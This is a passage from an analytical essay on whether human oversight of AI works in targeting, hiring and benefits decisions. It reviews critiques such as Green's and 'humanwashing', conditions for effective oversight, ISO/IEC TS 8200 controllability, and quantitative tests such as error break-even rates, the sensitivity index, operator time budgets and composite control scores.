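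An operator can approve wrong targets without any automation bias. Suppose commanders accept targets that the system rates as 90% certain, and the rating is accurate. One suggestion in ten is then wrong before any operator sees it, and an operator who approves them all may be following her orders perfectly. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that senior officers are at fault if they write procedures telling staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

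Kahn and colleagues cite reports that during the American war in Iran, the Maven system brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Before 2026, one American corps had used Maven to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000, which left fewer people who might spot a mistake.

The Pentagon has said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but this assurance does not show how long that person spends reviewing each decision. Time stamps and a count of rejected targets would be much more informative, but armed forces rarely publish either.

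### Green's objection and "humanwashing"

The public policy scholar Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. His 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world. He found that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

According to Wilson and colleagues, Green argues that when a policy wrongly assumes people can oversee an algorithm, an agency can adopt a flawed one because the promise of human review makes it look acceptable. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency can avoid responsibility by blaming the reviewer. Elish had described a similar shift of blame after accidents, but Green adds that the policy helped bring the flawed system into use. According to Sterz and colleagues, he proposes requiring institutions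 to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

The experiments support Green's premise fairly well, but they do not test his two consequences, which concern how agencies behave. Evidence for those would have to show that agencies bought worse software because a person was going to review it, or that they escaped liability more often. His remedy is also compatible with keeping oversight requirements, since a forced-error test before launch, as Spain's AI agency suggests, would supply the kind of evidence he asks for.

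Wilson and colleagues extend the criticism to language. They call it "humanwashing", after greenwashing, when a company or commentator mentions a "human in the loop" to make a system look safe without saying what the human does. They mainly criticize the word "loop". In engineering, a control loop runs from a sensor to a controller to a motor and back, and a person can be part of it. In everyday speech, keeping someone in the loop means only keeping them informed, so the phrase may suggest control that the person doesn't have.

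They argue that a system for decisions about people usually has no control loop in the old sense. A tool that ranks job applicants takes in CVs and produces a list, and nothing flows back to the source of the CVs. This objection has less force for weapons. A ship's gun that tracks a boat, fires and corrects its aim is such a loop, and an officer who can halt it is literally in the loop, though he may have too little time to act.

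Wilson and colleagues add that the label can help a firm avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, though the SCHUFA judgment has left less room for this than they suggest. They also recommend responding to any claim that a human is in the loop by asking what effect that person has on the decisions and whether anyone has measured it, which is sound advice regardless of the judgment.

### Conditions for oversight that works

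Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism, including the irony that the people whose weaknesses an AI system is meant to overcome are often the ones who must supervise it. But they also cite cases in which operators did find a system's errors, and so they try to work out what makes the difference. They propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

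- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button or a report that nobody reads does not count.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. She does not need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control: she can decide on that action and carry it through. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving cars on a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander fails this condition.
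- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

They argue that the first three together make her morally responsible for what happens. Responsibility alone is not enough, because a person who knew she could stop a harm may not have cared to. Their account differs most from Article 14 on this point, since the article covers at length what an overseer can know and do but does not address what she wants.

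The fourth condition may help explain the hiring experiment. Participants could reject any recommendation and knew that the generic AI used gender, but some told interviewers that they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. Different instructions from the employer might influence a recruiter in that position much more than a clearer display would.

In a paper that came out of a seminar of specialists in 2025, Gaube and colleagues turn such conditions into questions an organisation can ask about itself. For monitoring, it can ask whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer can notice it, and whether she interprets it correctly. For intervention, it can ask whether she has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether there is an action that would work in time. In the Patriot incidents, oversight failed on the first question because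 information that friendly aircraft were approaching was not reliably available.

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. This guards against a weakness in the four conditions, which are so general that a defender could explain away any failure by saying that one of them must have been missing. Under this definition, a hospital could meet every condition on paper and still find that its oversight was ineffective because its patients were no safer.

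They also distinguish three levels of ambition. At the lowest level, a person takes over when the system fails. At the middle level, the person detects the system's errors and decides whether to override them. At the highest level, the person and the AI together outperform either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison uses the highest level as its standard, but a hospital might reasonably settle for the middle one.

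One overseer can seldom do all of this. Gaube and colleagues want some people to watch individual outputs, some to look for patterns over weeks, with the power to have the system retrained, and some to enforce legal duties. But adding overseers does not always make a system safer. In a hiring case that Gaube and colleagues worked through, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. The same could happen with the two people who must confirm a biometric match under Article 14.

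Even effective oversight can weaken over time, because using AI can erode the skills needed to check it. Gaube and colleagues cite a study that investigated this risk among doctors who perform colonoscopies. They also think real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made up of many interacting agents.

Bryson's *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary* (2026) defends control at the level of institutions. The chapter, which grew out of a 2025 talk to a transatlantic meeting, is meant to help the United States, the EU and other NATO members and partners cooperate. It compares the strengths of the American military's approach and the EU's, and examines recent cases in which control appears to have failed. According to Hertie School's *Human-centred control of AI is both possible and necessary* (2026), Bryson concludes that AI in international security must follow ethical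 rules, and that humans must create and safeguard those rules.

The experiments provide little evidence for or against this claim, because they measure how a person responds to a recommendation within a few seconds, while Bryson's condition concerns who decides which systems an army may use and under what rules. If a trial showed a defence ministry that its officers caught only half of a system's errors, the ministry could refuse to buy the system.

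## Measuring human control

A ministry or firm has to decide what to measure before it can test its overseers. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), looks for a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, so testers need to know what would have happened without the overseer. To find out, they can plant errors, as in AESIA's forced-error mode, or run the same cases with and without the overseer.

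*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a test in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while testers record whether they detect faulty outputs, step in when necessary and override accurately. Testers can also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining an output. These studies are expensive and need people who know how to run experiments on human behaviour. A result from one hospital may not hold in another, or after a software update. But the paper warns that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always claim in hindsight that it chose the best available option.

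### A test for each property

Each of the eight properties used to compare the five legal and policy texts needs its own test.

| Property | Possible test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the system | Questions about what an output means and when the system fails | Whether she uses this knowledge under pressure |
| Understanding of the situation | Questions during a frozen simulation | Situations that the simulation leaves out |
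| Time to decide | Seconds from alert to decision, compared with the time available | Alerts that arrive together |
| Power to intervene or stop | Seconds from command to safe halt, including with a poor radio link | Pressure from superiors not to use it |
| Predictability | New cases in which she has to predict what the system will do | Cases that nobody thought of |
| Resistance to over-reliance | Share of faulty outputs caught and share of correct outputs wrongly rejected | Boredom after months of use |
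| Traceability | Share of outputs that an investigator can reconstruct from the logs | Whether anyone understood them at the time |
| Accountable person with authority | A drill in which she has to stop the system without asking permission | Whether she is the right person to blame |

Comprehension and prediction tests are the cheapest. A tester could ask the recruiter what a matching score of 0.83 means, then show her ten new pairs of CVs and ask which one in each pair the tool will rank higher. Someone who guesses will get about five right, and will get six or more right 38% of the time, so a score of six is almost no evidence that she can predict the tool's rankings. A score of nine or more would be convincing, because someone guessing would score that high only about once in a hundred attempts.

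The best-established test of whether someone understands the situation is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Testers freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions. On the warship with the small boats, they might ask the weapons officer where boat 7 is, whether it is hostile and where it will be in a minute. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier systematic reviews, identified 38 measurement tools, including self-ratings, observers' ratings and physiological signals. Most had little evidence of validity. SAGAT had the most evidence, although users found it awkward.

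SAGAT requires freezing the task, which is impossible during a real attack. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) name this limit in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*. They looked for an alternative in recordings of brain activity, using electrodes on 29 people and near-infrared light on 24. In another method, SPAM, people answer the questions while the task continues, but an officer who is answering a question about boat 7 is not watching boat 8. Endsley (2021) compared SPAM with SAGAT in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*.

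Good awareness does not guarantee good decisions either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 87 studies and found only a moderate association between awareness and performance. A tester should therefore also record what the officer does after the simulation restarts.

Overseers' sense of control is easy to record but hard to interpret. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared drivers' sense of control with their behaviour in a simulator. Twenty-four drivers overtook slower traffic on a country road while automation helped to steer. In every automated trial, the system failed to detect a motorcyclist and gave no warning, so only the driver could prevent a crash. Afterwards, the drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control" from 1 to 10. The more the driver and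 the automation pulled the steering wheel in different directions, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions.

The drivers all came from one university's student and research community, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method. The method is still worth copying for weapons and recruitment tools, because people's ratings of their control can differ from what their behaviour shows. For example, a driver who rates her control at 9 but hits the motorcyclist did not have enough control.

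An investigator who was not involved could test the logs by picking 100 past outputs and trying to reconstruct each one: the input, the software version, what the overseer saw, what she did and when. If 92 can be reconstructed, the logs are 92% complete. The eight failures would be more worrying if they all came from nights when the radio link was down. Overrides should be recorded too, and the questions Punzi and colleagues wrote for providers cover how a system logs them.

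### What ISO/IEC TS 8200 adds

To measure how long an AI system takes to stop, an engineer has to know when it has stopped and whether it is then safe. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, provides definitions for this. It mainly offers guidance to designers and users. Following it does not give companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, as following a harmonised European standard would.

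Under TS 8200, a system is controllable if it meets two conditions:

- It can represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- It can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and these change its state.

If the warship's guns are in automatic mode but the officer's screen does not show this, the first condition fails, even if his stop button works. If the screen is correct but the guns do not respond to the button until they have finished firing, the second condition fails. An engineer can test both conditions without studying the officer.

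ISO/IEC define a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any uncertain state. If a commander orders a drone to break off and nobody can tell whether it has done so, testers have to count the drone's state as unsafe. This is stricter than checking only that the command was sent, and it helps define "safe state" in Article 14, which the Act leaves open.

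The specification also recommends that each state last long enough to test, be observable by qualified people, for instance through logs, and be reached through a defined set of operations. A tester can then record the command, the states before and after it, and the number of seconds between the two states.

Handing over control takes time and effort and introduces uncertainty, because one controller has to release the controls and another has to take them over. For a few seconds, each may think the other is in charge, or neither may be in charge. ISO/IEC count time, energy and side effects as costs of control, and say that a handover should ideally stay within reasonable limits on time and complexity. An army could therefore time the handover separately and look for moments when nobody could have stopped the weapon.

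The definitions suit real-time control better than prior control. A system is in an "out of control state" if it is unsafe and cannot receive or carry out instructions, for example because communication has failed. The US directive could permit a loitering munition without a radio link, but the munition would arguably be in that state from launch, even if its commander had set tight limits and it did what she intended.

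The controller under TS 8200 can be a person or another external agent, so a system supervised only by other software could meet both conditions. ISO/IEC describe controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. The test of the stop function comes first, because measuring how quickly an officer notices a mistake is of little use if she cannot stop the weapon.

### Errors caught and errors added

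Suppose a benefits office uses software to propose how much aid each family should receive, and an official reviews every proposal. Of 1,000 proposals in this hypothetical example, 50 are wrong. The official corrects 30 of these (60%). She also rejects 38 of the 950 correct proposals (4%) and replaces each with a wrong amount.

| | No overseer | The official | Random rejection at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
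| Wrong proposals that get through | 50 | 20 | 46 or 47 |
| Correct proposals rejected | 0 | 38 | 64 or 65 |
| Errors left | 50 | 58 | About 111 |

If each wrong rejection counts as an error, the office makes eight more errors with her than without her. She would have to wrongly reject fewer than 30 correct proposals to reduce the total. The general rule is that oversight reduces the number of errors only if

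*f* < *p* × *h* ÷ (1 − *p*)

where *f* is the share of correct outputs she wrongly rejects, *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong and *h* is the share of wrong outputs she catches. Here the break-even rate is 0.05 × 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 3.2%. If the supplier improved the software until only 1% of proposals were wrong, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.6%. An official who had not changed at all would then do more harm than before.

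The calculation assumes that she repairs every error she catches. In the experiment on low-confidence answers, people who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 29% of the time. At that rate she would repair about nine of the 30, and 79 errors would remain.

She rejects 68 of the 1,000 proposals, an override rate of 6.8%. This rate doesn't show that she reads them, because someone who rejected 6.8% of the proposals at random would have the same rate and catch only three or four of the 50 errors. The rate is still useful as a warning when it is close to zero or changes suddenly. To judge how good she is, the office needs both the share of wrong proposals she catches and the share of correct ones she rejects.

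Counting every error equally is also a choice. A wrong proposal might leave a family without money for food, while a wrong rejection might only delay a payment. If accepting a wrong proposal is *k* times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the official prevents 30*k* units of harm and causes 38, so her oversight reduces total harm if *k* is more than about 1.3. The office has to choose *k* before it can say whether her oversight is effective, and officials could reasonably choose different values.

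### The sensitivity index

The official's two rates both depend on how well she can tell wrong proposals from correct ones and on how suspicious a proposal must look before she rejects it. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology, measures these separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to detect inaccurate and unfair outputs.

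In its simplest version, each proposal looks more or less suspicious to the official. Correct proposals vary around one average, and wrong ones vary equally widely around a higher average, both in a bell curve. She rejects every proposal that looks more suspicious than her threshold. The sensitivity index, written *d'*, is the distance between the two averages, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) expresses in standard deviations. A tester can calculate it from the two rates:

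*d'* = *z*(share of wrong outputs caught) − *z*(share of correct outputs wrongly rejected)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It gives about 0.25 for 60% and about −1.75 for 4%, so the official's *d'* is about 2.0. An official who rejected proposals at random would reject equal shares of wrong and correct ones, so *d'* would be zero. As *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains, someone with a *d'* of zero cannot tell signal from noise.

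Three officials can have the same *d'* of about 2.0 and leave very different numbers of errors, because they set different thresholds:

| Official | Wrong proposals caught | Correct proposals rejected | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 42 of 50 | 151 of 950 | 19.3% | 159 |
| As in the example | 30 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 6.8% | 58 |
| Reluctant to reject | 16 of 50 | 6 of 950 | 2.2% | 40 |

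The official who is reluctant to override the AI looks the laziest but leaves the fewest errors. Telling her to override more often would make the results worse. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of how people use recommendations, likewise reports that a tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. A low override rate therefore does not prove automation bias. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy and agreement with the AI can also conceal how a system's design has moved its users' thresholds.

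The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the standard formula for this threshold to model autonomous weapons. In the benefits office, there are 19 correct proposals for every wrong one. If both mistakes are equally bad, the official should reject a proposal only when what she sees is at least 19 times as likely to come from a wrong proposal as from a correct one, as the reluctant official does. The official in the original example rejects when it is only about 4.5 times as likely, which would be the best threshold if a missed error were about four times as bad as a wrong rejection.

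The index assumes bell curves that may not fit the data, and its formula gives no finite value if someone catches every planted error or none. An official could have a *d'* of 3 for arithmetic mistakes and zero for discrimination, and a single figure for all errors would hide that difference. Unfair outputs are particularly hard to include in a test because the tester must know beforehand which outputs are unfair.

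A more common problem is that the test is too small. Suppose a tester mixes 20 wrong proposals with 50 correct ones, and the official catches 12 of the wrong ones and rejects two of the correct ones. Her catch rate is 60% and her false-rejection rate is 4%, the same as before. But her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, and her true false-rejection rate anywhere from 1% to 13%. The second range includes the break-even rate of about 3.2%, so the test cannot show whether she helps. Distinguishing 4% from 3.2% would take roughly 2,300 correct proposals, or 115 hours of work at three minutes each. An office could collect that evidence over several months of normal work if someone independently checked a random sample of the proposals she accepts and rejects.

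### A time budget

An officer who can recognise every mistake still needs to act in time. Suppose she supervises two loitering munitions by radio. When one is about to attack, the system alerts her, and she has 20 seconds to make the munition break off. She needs 16 seconds to notice the alert, assess the picture and decide. Sending the command and waiting for the munition to turn away takes another three.

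She can handle one alert within the 20-second limit, because she takes 16 seconds to decide and the munition takes 3 more to break off. If the second munition sends an alert at the same moment, she can start on it only after deciding about the first. She then decides about the second after 32 seconds, and it breaks off after 35, which is 15 seconds too late. A test with one munition at a time would not reveal this problem. To handle both alerts in time, she would have to decide each case within 8.5 seconds.

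The operator can handle the second alert only if it comes at least 15 seconds after the first. If alerts come at random, once a minute on average, there is about a 22% chance that the next one will come sooner than that. Yet she would be busy for only 16 seconds in an average minute, so a planner who looked only at her average workload might conclude that she had time for a third munition.

An average decision time can mislead. Suppose an operator takes 16 seconds on average to decide on an alert, and her times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of three seconds. If she has 17 seconds to decide, she would be too late in more than a third of cases, even with a single munition. She would need about 21 seconds to decide in time for 95% of alerts. A useful test report therefore gives the time within which an operator handles 95% or 99% of alerts, and the number of systems the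 operator was watching.

The army could assign a second officer, so that each handles one munition. It could also have a munition break off automatically unless someone confirms the attack within 17 seconds. On Baum and Laux's account, the officer's involvement would then be constitutive, because the attack could not go ahead without her. This works for a munition that can fly on and circle again, but it would not suit an air-defence gun, because the people the gun protects could die if it held fire.

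### One score for control

Officials who compare many systems may want a single number for human control. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose one for state cyber weapons that choose their targets without human approval of each attack. They score five dimensions of human control from 0 to 1, multiply each score by a weight and add the results.

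| Dimension | Weight | What earns a low score | What earns a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | Nobody documented the system's behaviour before use | People know how it behaves in all intended conditions |
| Predict | 0.25 | The user cannot see how it selects targets | The user can list the possible targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | There is no way to abort | A named operator can abort at any time |
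| Time | 0.10 | An action is irreversible as soon as anyone can see it | There are hours or more in which to intervene |
| Audit | 0.10 | No log of individual actions survives | An outside body can review the logs |

These descriptions are the most useful part of the proposal, because they give different raters the same things to look for. Nayak and colleagues tested this by having three runs of a large language model score the same twelve cases. The runs agreed closely, although three runs of one model are likely to agree more than three human experts would.

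Adding the scores causes a more serious problem. The weights sum to one, so a system that scores 0 on override and 1 on the other four dimensions gets 0.70. Nobody can stop that system, yet it outscores all eleven real operations that Nayak and colleagues examined. The highest-scoring operation, at 0.66, was Volt Typhoon, in which Chinese hackers kept access to American infrastructure for years.

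A score of 0.70 would still fail their threshold, which is 0.875 when the most civilian-looking target has an 85% chance of being civilian. But a system with 0.60 for override and 1 for everything else would score 0.88 and pass, even though their minimum for override is about 0.93. They acknowledge this in a footnote and require a check of each dimension alongside the total, but the total adds little once that check is done.

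The threshold mixes different kinds of quantity because, for every dimension except override, the required score equals the probability that the target is civilian. Demanding better understanding of a weapon that might hit a hospital is reasonable, but there is no clear reason why an 85% chance of hitting civilians should require a score of exactly 0.85 on a documentation scale.

Nayak and colleagues call their weights illustrative and "not fitted", and they found no published survey of experts that ranked these five dimensions. They gave override the largest weight, 0.30, partly because Article 14 requires a way to stop the system. That requirement supports a heavy weight but not that specific figure. They designed a panel of 8 to 15 experts to set better weights but did not convene it. Their main finding doesn't depend on the weights, since all eleven operations fell short on all five dimensions.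 The evidence for their one example of an adequate system, a hypothetical defensive system, is much weaker. They scored it 0.91, but the language model's three runs produced scores between 0.80 and 0.82, below the threshold.

A simple alternative is to use the lowest dimension score as the overall score. The system that nobody can stop then gets zero, and the one with 0.60 for override gets 0.60. However, improvements in the other dimensions no longer count. Two systems whose lowest score is 0.5 for override would tie even if one had much more complete logs. A missile interceptor that nobody can recall after launch would also score zero, although the crew may have controlled it well by limiting when it could fire.

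*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) multiplies the values for six dimensions, including human oversight, instead of adding them. It takes the sixth root of the product and then applies a deduction for unresolved risk. If any dimension is zero, the whole score is zero, but high values elsewhere can offset a value just above zero. A company with 0.1 for human oversight, 1 for the other five dimensions and no unresolved risk would get 0.68. The paper recommends leaving the dimensions unweighted so that nobody silently favours one of them, though equal weights are also a choice. For anyone who does use weights, it sensibly advises recording who chose them, on what authority and how often someone reviews them.

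It is better to set a separate minimum for each dimension and compare only the systems that meet all of them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a similar rule for AI in general, which Ahn has not tested. It excludes uses that violate minimum rights, then weighs the remaining options. For the munitions, an army might require that officers handle 95% of alerts in time and catch at least 90% of planted errors, and only then consider price or range. A buyer would get a short list of results for each system, which takes longer to read than one number but shows the system's weaknesses.

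### Judgements that measurements cannot settle

Someone still has to choose the minimum. A test can show that 20 wrong aid decisions in 1,000 get past the official, but not whether that is acceptable. Baum and Laux point out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". The families who lose money, the taxpayers who would fund a second official and the minister who answers to both may each accept a different number of errors. Unless a parliament or a regulator sets a limit, the supplier or the office will choose one.

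Measurements also cannot establish whether a target is lawful. Situation-awareness questions can show that the officer knew a family was in the farm truck, but whether the expected harm to the family is excessive remains a legal judgement about that attack. Nayak and colleagues' threshold requires the military advantage to be at least 15 times the harm, a ratio they note no court has adopted. They would have to express a destroyed rocket launcher and a dead child in the same unit before anyone could apply it. Fairness raises a similar difficulty in civilian systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that fairness has several definitions and a system cannot satisfy them all at once, so somebody has to choose one before a tester can count the failures.

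Finally, a measurement can show who could have prevented a death without settling who is responsible for it. Suppose the second munition hits the truck because the officer's command arrives 15 seconds late. Time stamps would show that she worked at her usual speed and could not have stopped it. That is a strong defence for her, and it shifts attention to the commander who gave her two munitions and the officials who approved the arrangement after testing it with one. The commander may reply that he relied on their approval, and the officials may reply that nobody told them she would have two. The logs cannot be used to settle this dispute, so the army needs a rule, made before the launch, that assigns responsibility for the number of weapons one officer supervises.
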